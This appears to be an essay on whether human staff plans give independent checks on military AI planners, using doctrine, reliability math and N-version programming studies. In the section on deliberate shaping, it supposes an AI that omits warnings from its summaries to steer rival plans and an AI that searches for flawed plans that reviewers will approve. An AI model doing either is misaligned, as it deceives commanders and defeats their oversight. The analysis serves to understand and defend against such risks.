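# Whether plans drafted by human staffs are independent of an AI planner's framing

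## How headquarters produce rival plans and how those plans can depend on a machine

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information for a commander, work out what the force could do, and turn the commander's decision into orders. Western staffs normally prepare several candidate plans, called courses of action (COAs), before the commander decides. Armed forces have recently begun to give part of this work to AI planners, which draft COAs or the analysis behind them.

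An AI planner can be wrong, and a commander in a hurry may not notice. One safeguard is to have human officers keep drafting rival plans for the commander to compare with the machine's. The protection this gives depends on the human plans holding up in cases where the machine's plan fails. They may well fail too when the officers and the machine use the same maps, doctrine and statement of the problem. No published study settles this for military staffs, so most of the evidence has to come from related fields, such as software engineering and the psychology of judgment.

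### From orders to a decision

The US Army plans operations using a procedure called the military decision-making process, and NATO uses a similar one. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), planning starts with a directive from a higher headquarters. Officers in a planning group then frame the problem by studying the area and the people and forces in it, and deciding what has to change.

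Next, in mission analysis, the officers extract tasks, limits, facts and assumptions from their orders and from intelligence. NATO staffs can set out the facts in three columns, headed factor, deduction and conclusion. In the manual's example, the factor is a seaport with limited capacity. The deduction is that heavy forces cannot deploy through it quickly, and the conclusion is that the force should send people ahead to enlarge it and have alternatives ready. NATO defines a factor as a statement "known to be true", and the conclusions drawn from the factors limit where the staff will look for solutions.

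When the officers do not know something, they make an assumption. NATO wants every assumption to be logical, realistic and necessary for planning to continue. The staff treats each one as a possible source of risk, and if it turns out to be false, they need a branch plan, which is an alternative for changed circumstances. The staff scrutinizes facts less. The manual provides for a reconnaissance team that goes out early to confirm critical parts of the analysis, but the team checks an item only if somebody thinks it doubtful or important enough to put on its list. An error is therefore more likely to go unnoticed if the staff records it as a fact than if they record it as an assumption.

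Mission analysis also produces a short account of what the staff has to solve. US Army staffs write a problem statement. In *Risk-Decision Methodology* (2025), Brender, a retired Army major who has taught the process, treats this statement as covering whatever stands between the force and its goal, including enemy units, terrain and any other constraints. NATO staffs write a restated mission (who, what, when, where and why) and an operations design, a conceptual overview of the whole operation. The commander approves these and adds guidance, including which enemy actions to plan against and, in broad terms, which courses of action to develop. By this point the staff has fixed the problem, the constraints, the assumptions and what counts as an option, which together make up the framing.

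The officers start drafting courses of action only at this point, typically in small teams. NATO encourages "originality and imagination" here, within the commander's intent and the operations design. The staff then wargames the surviving drafts by playing them through against the enemy's likely responses, and compares them before the commander picks one. Brender points out that the rejected plans become branch plans, and also deception plans, since a plan that could have worked makes a believable feint.

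Staffs often do worse than this in practice. Brender describes staffs that habitually produce the one course the commander wants "with two throwaways", so the human rival plan was often weak before any machine was involved. This is partly because time is short. NATO advises a headquarters that plans in sequence with its subordinates to spend no more than a third of the available time reaching the commander's decision, and lets the commander order a single course of action in an emergency. In a handbook on the Army's process, the Center for Army Lessons Learned also warns staffs unfamiliar with the steps that early errors "become increasingly problematic as planning continues".

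### The test that plans be different

The staff screens each course of action (COA) before it reaches the commander. Under the US Army's five criteria, a COA must be suitable, feasible, acceptable, distinguishable and complete. Brender explains distinguishability as COAs "being substantively different from one another". *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, a planning card from the Marine Corps Association, words the criterion as "COAs differ from each other". NATO calls its counterpart exclusivity, and has officers check that a COA is "sufficiently varied from other COAs to clearly differentiate its comparative advantages and disadvantages".

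The test has the sensible purpose of stopping a staff from offering the commander three versions of the same plan. But an officer who applies it compares the plans with each other. None of these wordings requires the officer to examine the facts on which the plans rest and work out whether one false fact would make them all fail.

Brender's own example shows the gap, though he uses it for another purpose. A unit has to get past enemy air defences, either by suppressing them with artillery or by using a deception to draw their attention elsewhere. These are plainly different plans, and in the example suppression gives the unit sixty minutes without enemy fire while deception gives it thirty. If the enemy also had a second battery that intelligence had missed, neither plan would deal with it, and the comparison of sixty minutes with thirty would be irrelevant. Brender mentions the necessary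 condition in passing when he writes that the course that removes the most risk is the most likely to succeed "if the data that was fed into the planning process was good".

### What AI planners do in headquarters now

The Pentagon unveiled a program called Agent Network on June 25, 2026, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. The Department of War's official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The program builds on the company Palantir's command software, which underlies the Maven Smart System, an existing Pentagon program. The regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America are partners. The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO,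 says the program's scope runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it).

The department states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. The announcement does not specify who else will draft the options they choose from. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) notes continuing concerns about the power and governance of such agents.

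General-purpose models have also entered staff work. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced a platform that began with Google's Gemini. In August 2026 the department added a version of ChatGPT, which *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes as a tool for document-heavy planning and logistics work. COA-GPT, an experimental research program, generates several courses of action at once. AI can therefore enter a headquarters' planning both at the end, when an option appears on the commander's screen, and much earlier, in the papers from which the officers plan.

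### Two senses of independence

In an invented case, a brigade with tanks has to cross a river and hold a road junction on the far side. The engineering database that the whole headquarters uses lists a road bridge with a load rating high enough for tanks. The rating is wrong, and the bridge can carry trucks but not tanks.

An AI planner with access to the database proposes that the brigade come down the valley road from the north and cross at night. The brigade's officers, who have not seen this proposal, write two plans of their own. In one, the brigade approaches through the forest to the south and crosses at dawn behind smoke. In the other, it comes from the west and waits a day for more artillery. All three plans send the tanks over the bridge, but they differ enough in route and timing to pass the distinguishability test easily, and the commander and staff could debate their merits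 at length.

The officers' plans are procedurally independent, meaning the officers drafted them without seeing the machine's output. A headquarters can arrange this by controlling who sees which file, and can later show that it did.

The commander needs the plans' errors to be independent, so that learning that one plan fails doesn't change the probability that the other fails. If S is the event that the staff's plan fails and M the event that the machine's plan fails, independence requires that P(S given M) = P(S). The bridge breaks this condition. If the machine's plan failed because the bridge could not take the tanks, both staff plans would have failed too. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several solutions fail together because of something they have in common.

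Procedural independence makes matters slightly worse here, because it makes the agreement look like evidence. When three plans use the same bridge, and two of them come from officers who never saw the machine's plan, a commander could reasonably take that as a point in the bridge's favour, even though all three rely on the same database entry for its rating. The rating may be wrong, but none of the plans allows for that possibility, so comparing them will not reveal it. Wargaming will not reveal it either if the wargame takes its data from the same place. When the chosen plan fails, the brigade's branch plan will depend on the same bridge.

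The errors in two plans can be more or less independent. If the enemy has mined the valley road, the machine's plan fails but the staff's approach through the forest still works, so the staff's plan protects against that danger. When the plans share some causes of failure but not others, the value of having the second plan can be calculated.

An officer can also have independent information without procedural independence. Suppose an officer reads the machine's entire plan and then sends an engineer to measure the bridge. The officer has lost all procedural independence but has the only independent information in the headquarters on the point that matters.

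### How the dependence gets in

The bridge entry is an example of a shared data feed, the most obvious channel. Headquarters share data on purpose, because units that disagree about where the enemy is will get in each other's way or worse. One of NATO's planning principles is to build a "shared comprehensive understanding of the environment". The agents in Agent Network scan the department's own intelligence and operational systems, where a staff officer would normally look too. Officers working in a separate room would still rely on the same data as the agents unless they had a separate source of information.

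A shared problem statement can do the same damage even when every fact in it is true. Suppose a brigade's purpose is to hold a junction, but its problem statement is "how to get the tanks over the bridge". Before anyone drafts a plan, that wording has excluded ferrying the tanks, bridging the river somewhere else, and sending lighter troops to the junction first. NATO's manual makes the restated mission and the operations design the "common basis" for every course of action. A staff needs some common basis so that the commander can compare the plans on equal terms, but whatever the basis leaves out will be missing from all of them. With an AI planner, it also matters who prepares the problem for it. Richards and Arrington report that in a 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base, the vendor of the best-scoring tool cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the narrative material before the software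 received anything. Such preparation involves choices about what is relevant, and if the human planners get the same package, they get those choices too.

Common doctrine and schooling have a more diffuse effect. Officers learn river crossings from a small set of manuals, and a useful AI planner will reflect the same manuals. Screening narrows the options further. As part of NATO's viability test, staff must adjust or reject any course of action that does not conform appropriately to Allied joint doctrine. This makes sense because troops execute best what they have practised, but it tends to remove unusual plans that might have failed for different reasons from the others. Military education may come to include AI as well. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, wants officers to learn AI as an integral part of operational planning, and wants exercises to include compulsory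 periods of reflection to counter automation bias (the habit of accepting a machine's output too readily) and strengthen independent judgment. That seems reasonable, but officers who learned to plan with the machine could reproduce its approach even when they plan separately from it.

A plan can also depend on the machine because the planner has seen the machine's output. A first answer influences later judgments even when people try to think afresh, an effect psychologists call anchoring. An officer who has seen the night crossing from the north may produce a set of variations on it. The machine's options arrive within seconds, usually before any human has started, so a headquarters that wants procedural independence has to withhold them from the planning teams deliberately. Even that may not be enough. The commander's guidance can describe in broad terms the courses of action the commander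 wants, so a commander who has read the machine's proposal can pass its outline to the staff without mentioning the source. Staffs with the habit Brender complains of, writing what the commander wants, will follow that outline.

A machine can also influence a human plan through earlier staff work that it drafted. This channel is harder to see, and it will probably grow the most as AI spreads through headquarters. Each section of a staff keeps a running estimate, a regularly updated assessment of its own field, such as intelligence, supply or engineering. Richards and Arrington call it the basic unit of staff work, which turns raw information into judgment that a commander can use. They propose starting with the running estimate when deciding where AI can help most, and reducing the human effort that goes into it. In the river example, suppose the database entry for the bridge carries the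 note "rating from old survey, inspect before heavy use". An AI system condenses the engineers' material into half a page and leaves out the note. The officers who plan the crossing read the half page. They have never seen the machine's plan, but what they know about the bridge depends on what an AI system included in the summary.

Richards and Arrington warn against cutting everywhere, because redundancy among people helps a headquarters survive a severed network link or the loss of a section chief. Redundancy also matters for keeping errors independent, which they do not discuss. If two officers read the raw engineering report, there are two chances that someone remembers the note.

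Finally, two planners who have shared nothing can still fail together, because some problems are hard for everyone. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, observes that staffs predict an enemy either by studying its doctrine or by generalising from its recent operations. Both methods rely on past experience, and neither can show when the enemy will do something unconventional. That limit applies both to an experienced officer and to a model with a large training set. If the enemy at the river does what no army has done before, both are likely to miss it, and both are likely to do well on the easy crossings. Over many operations, their failures will cluster in the hard cases. Preventing this would require planners who find different problems hard, and keeping the two separate is not enough.

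### Honest error and deliberate shaping

So far the wrong bridge entry has been an accident, such as a clerk's slip. Accidental errors occur independently of the plans, so some affect facts that every plan uses and others affect facts that only one plan uses. A rival plan helps against the second kind.

An enemy who feeds false data into the shared picture has no reason to spread the falsehoods evenly. If the enemy wants to stop the brigade at the river, it makes more sense to forge the bridge's load rating than the state of the forest tracks, because all the plans need the bridge. The enemy can do this without knowing anything about the AI planner, since a competent officer can see from a map where any sensible brigade would cross and falsify the data about that crossing. The second plan then gives less protection than its record against honest errors would suggest, because the enemy has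 targeted the part it shares with the first.

People on one's own side can also distort information without hostile intent. Gallitelli recounts that in Vietnam the Pentagon used the count of enemy dead as a measure of progress, and units exaggerated the count to please their superiors. Because such errors lean in one direction, they bias every planner who uses the figures in the same way.

An AI system that pursues aims its commanders did not set could distort planning without forging a database entry. If the same system writes the running estimates and also proposes a plan, it can leave out the surveyor's note and put a reassuring report at the top of the pile. This would favour its own plan and steer the officers' rival plans away from anything that would contradict it. Whether or not any system in service behaves this way, a human plan protects against such a system only to the extent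 that the officers' information reaches them by a route the system does not control.

Accidental errors and deliberate shaping require different checks. A headquarters that inspects the same ten facts before every operation will eventually catch some clerical errors among them. But an adversary who learns the list, whether an enemy intelligence service or a machine with access to the headquarters' files, can falsify an eleventh fact instead. Checks against deliberate shaping therefore have to be hard to predict, and someone outside the shared system has to carry them out, such as an engineer who goes to the river with a tape measure.

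## What a second plan is worth when it shares the first plan's errors

How much a second plan protects the commander depends on how often each plan fails and on how often they fail together.

Let p1 be the chance that the staff's plan fails and p2 the chance that the machine's plan fails. Score each plan 1 if it fails and 0 if it works. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both plans fail, so the average of that product over many operations is the chance of a joint failure. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The averages here are p1 and p2. The covariance is the error correlation r times the two standard deviations, and a score that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of sqrt(p(1-p)). So:

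P(both fail) = p1·p2 + r·sqrt(p1(1-p1)·p2(1-p2))

If each plan fails 20% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Error correlation r | Both plans fail | At least one plan works | Staff's plan fails, given that the machine's plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 96% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 84% |

A single plan works 80% of the time. A second plan adds at most 16 percentage points if its errors are independent of the first plan's, but only about 3 if the two plans' errors have a correlation of 0.8.

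The formula does not explain where r comes from. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single coefficient could describe joint failure, because the chance of failing together varies from one problem to the next. They modelled that variation and found that it makes failures correlated even between people who have never been in contact.

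### Hard problems make separate planners fail together

Eckhardt and Lee studied software that several teams write separately to the same requirements, so that a computer can run every version and take the majority's answer. They defined separate development strictly, with each version an independent random draw from all the programs that programmers might write for the task. For each input x, they defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that would fail on x. Later writers call this the difficulty of x.

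On any one input, two versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x) squared. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² across inputs. That average exceeds the square of the average by exactly the variance of θ:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both coins land tails together with probability 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give, although neither coin affects the other.

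The effect is much larger when difficulty varies more. Suppose that a staff and a machine each err with probability 0.05 on 80% of planning problems and with probability 0.8 on the other 20%. Each errs on 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 20% of problems. Both err on 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 13%, where independence would give 4%. This corresponds to an r of about 0.56 in the first formula. The errors are correlated because both sides face the same problem. If the machine has erred, the chance that the problem was hard rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance that the staff have also erred rises from 20% to 65%.

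These numbers are invented, but the effect would also apply to good planners with low error rates. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs with an average failure rate of two in 10,000, in which no program failed on almost 99% of inputs. Taking the majority answer of five versions cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, whereas assuming independence predicted a factor of more than 100,000. To get below one failure in a billion, a designer would need seventeen versions, rather than the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

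Adding more opinions can make a majority vote less reliable. In another of their examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven versions and then rose, because on some inputs more than half of the programmers would err, and on those inputs a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Similarly, in the planning problems above, three planners voting on a yes-or-no question are wrong 18.5% of the time, but the figure rises back towards 20% as more planners vote.

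All of this concerns averages over the staffs and machines a headquarters might have had. Eckhardt and Lee point out that two specific software versions may never fail on the same input, and a particular staff and machine may likewise share no errors. A headquarters would have to measure how often its own pair fails together.

### What agreement says about the bridge

Two plans can both fail for quite different reasons, and a commander who compares them may notice that they conflict. A yes-or-no question offers no such warning, because two wrong answers to it are the same answer. Suppose the commander in the river example asks the staff and the machine separately whether the bridge will hold the tanks, and their error rates are the ones above. (An 80% error rate on a yes-or-no question is worse than tossing a coin. It makes sense only where something points both sides the wrong way, as the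 false load rating does.)

Both plans are wrong 13% of the time and both are right 73% of the time, so they agree in 86% of cases. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.13/0.86, or about 15%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 4% of the time and right 64% of the time, so the chance that they are wrong when they agree would be 0.04/0.68, or about 6%. Either plan alone has a 20% chance of being wrong. Agreement lowers that to about 15%, but a commander who assumes independence will believe it is about 6%.

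When the machine is wrong about the bridge, the officers also contradict it less often, in 35% of cases rather than the 80% expected if their errors were independent of the machine's.

The 15% figure is an average over easy and hard problems. An agreed answer is wrong about 0.3% of the time on the easy ones and 94% of the time on the hard ones, so a commander who knew this problem was hard would do better to reject the agreed answer. Evidence of whether the problem is easy or hard, such as the age of the bridge survey, could therefore be more useful than the second opinion.

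### Planners who find different problems hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population, so that both find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If method A has difficulty θA(x) and method B has difficulty θB(x), then

P(both fail) = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

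Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the problems that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their errors were independent. The table below keeps each method's error rate at 20% and changes only how much their hard problems overlap.

| Share of the machine's hard problems that are also hard for the staff | Both wrong | Chance of error when they agree |
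|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13% | 15% |
| 50% | 7.4% | 10% |
| 20% (overlap by chance) | 4% | 6% |
| 0% | 1.8% | 3% |

Two sides' errors can be negatively correlated if they err in opposite directions. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes faults in two programs that never made both fail at once, because one program's wrong output was always a 1 and the other's was always a 0. Similarly, if an officer's only mistakes were rejecting sound bridges and a machine's only mistakes were accepting weak ones, they could never both be wrong about the same bridge.

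Counting on negative correlation would be rash. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming it in a real application. They mention one experiment in which Littlewood and Miller did find it, and call that case "rather a contrived one".

A more modest result favours using different methods. If two planners using method A would fail together as often as two using method B, a mixed pair fails together no more often than either matched pair. Where θA and θB are the methods' probabilities of failing on a given problem, (θA − θB)² is never negative, so the average of θA·θB across problems cannot exceed the midpoint between the averages of θA² and θB². Littlewood and colleagues warn that if method B is much less reliable than A, the mixed pair can do worse than two planners who both use A, even when B's errors fall mostly on different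 problems. They also note that two individually weaker methods can make a better pair than the two best ones if they differ enough. The next most accurate planner available is therefore not necessarily the best check on a headquarters' AI planner.

The models so far assume that the two sides work in perfect isolation, which a real headquarters cannot arrange. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, extended the models to chance events that affect both sides while they work, such as a correction to the specification. These events add another term to the chance of joint failure, the covariance they cause on each problem, averaged over all problems. Shared schooling does not need this extra term, because Salako and Strigini treat the "mental blind spots" it produces as problems that are hard for both sides, which the covariance of difficulty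 already includes.

The AI-written summary that may leave out the surveyor's note is an event of this kind. Suppose that on a certain type of crossing each side errs 10% of the time if the summary includes the note and 70% if it doesn't, and that the summary omits the note half the time. Each side then errs 40% of the time, and both err 25% of the time, compared with 16% if their errors on such crossings were independent. If each side received its own separately prepared summary, equally likely to omit the note, the joint failure rate would fall to 16% without either summary getting any better. Salako and Strigini prove that replacing a shared influence with two separate ones of the same quality never makes the average result worse, provided the two sides work in statistically identical ways or the influence pushes their errors in the same direction.

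Simply removing a shared influence carries no such guarantee. If higher headquarters corrects a mistake in its orders and sends the correction to both the staff and the machine, both become less likely to fail. Officers who never received it would be more isolated but wrong more often. Salako and Strigini conclude that complete isolation is not always the best compromise.

### Counting the same evidence twice

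A commander who knew how far the two sources overlapped could discount their agreement. People often fail to do this, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2017), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found in experiments that many people treat overlapping signals as separate evidence. They scored participants on a scale where 0 means allowing fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 among the 47 people who received correlated signals and 0.05 among another 47 whose signals were uncorrelated. With higher stakes, the median for correlated signals was still 0.65.

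Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, calculate what the mistake costs. In their model a person estimates an unknown quantity, such as the weight that the bridge can bear, and the loss is the square of the error. The world contains many equally noisy clues whose errors are independent of each other. The person averages the clues they have, the AI averages the clues it has, and the person then sees the AI's average. Three precisions (one divided by the variance) describe how much is known: τ0 for what anyone would believe beforehand, τH for the person's clues and τA for the AI's. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already had. The person judges the precision of each source correctly but treats the two as independent. The expected loss is then

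1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA

The first term is the loss with no overlap. The second is a penalty for overlap, which arises because the AI contributed less new information and the person counted the shared clues twice.

Without the AI, the person's loss would be 1/(τ0 + τH). Amin and colleagues show that if λ is below one half, seeing the AI's answer always helps. If λ is above one half, it helps only when τA exceeds (2λ − 1)(τ0 + τH). A weak AI that mostly repeats what the person already knows therefore leaves them worse off than having no AI.

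Suppose an officer has ten reports on the bridge and an AI system has five, four of which the officer has also read. Suppose also that general knowledge of such bridges is worth another ten reports, and set the precision of ten reports to 1. The officer's expected squared error without the AI is 0.500. It would rise to 0.528 if the officer added the AI's average as if it were separate evidence, and fall to 0.493 if the officer allowed correctly for the overlap. If the AI passed on only the one new report instead of its average, the error would fall to 0.476.

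Better AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If a new system draws more clues from the same databases, it picks up familiar and unfamiliar ones in about the same proportion, so λ hardly changes. λ does change when the AI gets a new kind of source, such as a sensor, or when people start looking at different things. In the model, once the AI is accurate enough, it does better alone than with help from a person who never learns to allow for overlap.

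The model fits a headquarters only loosely. The commander stands in for the person and the staff's conclusions for the person's own clues, but commanders choose between plans and do not usually average two numbers. Amin and colleagues also leave measuring λ to future work. Still, the mistake looks correctable. In a simpler version of the experiment, Enke and Zimmermann found a median neglect score of zero, and drawing people's attention to the overlap changed their beliefs substantially. A briefing that lists the sources common to both plans might do the same for a commander, though none of the participants in these experiments were commanders or were making decisions in a war.

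### When someone chooses the problem

Every average above depends on how often each kind of problem comes up. In the worked example, 20% of problems are hard, and both plans are wrong 13% of the time. An enemy who can make every problem hard raises that error rate to 64%. If the enemy does this in only a fifth of operations and the rest have the usual mix, the rate rises to 23%.

A low average correlation can hide such a danger. Suppose that on 99% of problems the two sides err independently, each 20% of the time, and that on the remaining 1% both always err because they share a corrupted data source. The overall error correlation is only about 0.04, and most people would treat errors with so low a correlation as independent. A trial of 100 randomly chosen problems would have a 37% chance of including none of the bad cases. Yet an enemy who knows how to corrupt the source can make both plans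 fail every time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the covariance equation to the similar problem of choosing two programs that watch a network for intruders. They observe that attackers control the mix of attacks, and recommend measuring how well each program detects each category of attack instead of reporting one average. They also note that an attacker who has to guess a separate password for each of several servers has more work with every added server, but if all the servers have the same defect, the extra ones add almost no work. Similarly, one forged load rating misleads every planner who uses the database.

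Zero covariance is therefore not enough for planners. In the earlier table, the staff and machine whose hard problems overlap by chance err together 4% of the time, as independence would predict. But 4% of problems are hard for both, and an enemy who can bring those about makes both err 64% of the time. If no problem is hard for both, the enemy can make both err at most 4% of the time (0.8 × 0.05). Protection against an enemy depends on how often both err on the worst kind of problem, and such problems may barely affect an average over ordinary exercises.

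Even with no enemy involved, an AI planner that compares thousands of candidate plans on a flawed map will tend to favour plans that look good because of the flaw. Its errors therefore cluster where the map is wrong, and officers who check the chosen plan against the same map will not find them.

An AI planner can also be optimized to win the staff's approval. Suppose that officers miss 2% of flawed plans. If the machine's flawed plans reach them at random, 2% get through. But a system that can predict the officers' verdicts and searches through 200 flawed candidates has about a 98% chance of finding at least one they would approve, if their misses are independent from plan to plan. A developer who trained a planner to win approval could produce a similar effect unintentionally, because a plan with a flaw that officers cannot see earns the same approval as a sound plan. The officers' 2% miss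 rate on ordinary plans would then be a poor estimate of how often they miss flaws in this machine's plans.

### Picking the plan that works

A second plan can be worth having even when its errors are strongly correlated with the first plan's. In the worked example, at least one side is right 87% of the time, compared with 80% for either alone. If two plans succeeded at these rates, having both could raise the commander's chance of success by up to seven percentage points. To gain all seven, the commander would have to choose the working plan whenever only one of them worked.

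Engineers can often avoid this difficulty. Littlewood and colleagues mostly analyse a reactor protection system in which either of two channels can shut the plant down whatever the other does, so nobody has to judge which channel is working. A commander usually has to commit the force to one plan and may have no safe equivalent of shutting down.

Let p be the chance that each plan fails, J the chance that both fail, and q the chance that the commander picks the working plan when only one works. The gain over having a single plan is

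2(p − J)(q − ½)

A commander who picks at random gains nothing from a second plan, and one who tends to pick the more polished plan could do worse than with only one if polished plans fail more often. Correlated errors also make good judgment less valuable. If the commander picks correctly three times out of four, a second plan adds 8 percentage points when its errors are independent, 3.5 when the error correlation is 0.56, as in the example, and 1.6 when it is 0.8.

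The commander can sometimes avoid choosing between the plans in advance. If the machine's plan fails early on a mined road and the brigade can still turn back, it can switch to the staff's plan through the forest, though it will have lost time and vehicles. A headquarters with few inspectors can also send them where the staff and the machine disagree. In the bridge example, they disagree in 14% of cases, and measuring the bridge in just those cases would cut the commander's error rate from 20% to 13%.

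When the commander does have to choose beforehand, comparing the plans requires better information than the plans used. If the shared database lists a mined valley road as clear, a wargame run on that database cannot reveal the mines, but a patrol sent to look at the road could.

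## Experiments with programs written separately from one specification

The theory predicts that separate teams will sometimes fail together, but not how often. The best measurements come from N-version programming, the method that Eckhardt and Lee modelled, in which separately written programs vote on the answer. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, traces the idea to an 1834 article on Charles Babbage's calculating engine, whose author wanted "separate and independent computers" to repeat each calculation. (Computers in 1834 were people.)

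Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA, had been developing the modern method since 1975. It relied on what Avizienis called a "fundamental conjecture", that teams working independently would rarely put identical faults into their programs. The rules therefore banned direct contact between teams, and a coordinating group answered all questions about the specification in writing. Avizienis worried about "fault leaks", through which two teams could pick up the same mistake, for example from a casual conversation or a flawed manual.

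Experiments in which programmers write separate programs from one specification are the closest controlled test of separate planning from one problem statement. The programmers never see each other's work, so they have procedural independence. Researchers can then run the programs a million times and check the answers to see whether the errors are independent too.

### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

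John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published the best-known of these experiments in 1986. Nine students in Virginia and eighteen in California each wrote a program for a simplified missile defence. The program takes a set of radar points, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions (for example, whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size) and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students spent an average of about 48 hours each and did not communicate about the work.

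Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program so that the tests would not filter out a fault shared by many programs. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 outputs per input with those of a reference program. They estimated that this was equivalent to about twenty years of use.

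The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. In Knight and Leveson's statistical test, the result was 100.51 standard deviations above the value expected under independence, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Three or more programs failed together on 704 inputs, and eight failed together on two. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would lead to three or more failing together less than once in the million inputs.

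In one pair, a program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs. A program from California failed on fewer than one input in a thousand overall, but it failed on all of those 323, so as a second opinion it would have been wrong every time the Virginia program was. The correlation between their errors was about 0.59.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and a preliminary analysis suggested that about half involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give a different answer when the computer rounds. Several students who used an angle to test whether three points lie on a line forgot that both 0 and 180 degrees indicate a line. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of mathematics, not to the specification.

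Different mistakes could also cause coincident failures. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently unrelated errors that showed up on the same inputs, because some special cases caused difficulty in several parts of the solution. Similarly, two plans could both fail when a river flooded if one underestimated the time needed to cross it and the other underestimated the fuel, even though each had enough slack for a normal crossing.

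### The critics and the later experiments

Avizienis and several former students argued that the experiment had tested a careless version of the method, and complained that the programs were student work. Knight and Leveson responded in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They wrote that the critics' own experiments had also used students, and that students' mistakes might well be more random than professionals'. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had written a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student who had none.

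The critics also considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the students had already tested their own programs, and that these programs failed less often than the ones in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. In another study, Leveson and Timothy Shimeall had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind coincident failures. Knight and Leveson suggested that people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. If so, a staff that wargames its own plans will tend to overlook the same cases in the wargame as in the planning.

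Another objection was that a six-page specification gave the programs little room to differ. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it left out how to solve the problem, whereas the 64-page specification in the latest UCLA experiment prescribed algorithms and data structures. I expect detailed planning guidance to narrow a staff's options in much the same way. As for whether the students worked in isolation, some were 3,000 miles apart and did not know each other, and all the correlated failures involved programs from both universities.

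The critics cited that UCLA experiment as evidence that a better process produces independent failures. But the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults in the programs, and Knight and Leveson found no sign that the researchers had tested whether the programs failed independently.

I think Knight and Leveson were right on the narrow question of independence. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991), Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues studied twenty versions of an aerospace program written by sixty programmers at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, this group, which included one of their critics, also found that failures were not independent. Bishop reports that taking the majority output of three of these programs made failures only four times rarer on average.

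The effect in 1986 may have been unusually large, though. Each launch condition is met if any suitable set of radar points passes a test, so a mistake about one set doesn't affect the result when another set passes. Unrelated mistakes in two programs therefore tend to show up on the same inputs. Bishop calls this error masking, and suggests that the launch problem could be "something of a 'worst case'" for it. Versions of the aerospace program still failed together, even though it had little scope for masking.

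The critics were also partly right that process matters. In *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), one of whom (Lyu) was among the original critics, gave the aerospace problem to 34 student teams in Hong Kong, with a corrected specification and about 1,200 acceptance tests. In 100,000 further tests, only four programs failed, and two programs failed together 57 times. Multiplying the programs' failure rates gives about 63 joint failures if they were independent, so there were no more than independence predicts, although four faulty programs are a small sample.

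The teams had made many of the same mistakes before the acceptance tests caught them. One fault was in 13 of the 34 programs. Four teams forgot to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits, as eleven of the American teams had done 17 years earlier. A large set of tests with known answers removed these shared faults, but a planning staff has no such tests.

### The same specification given to AI coding agents

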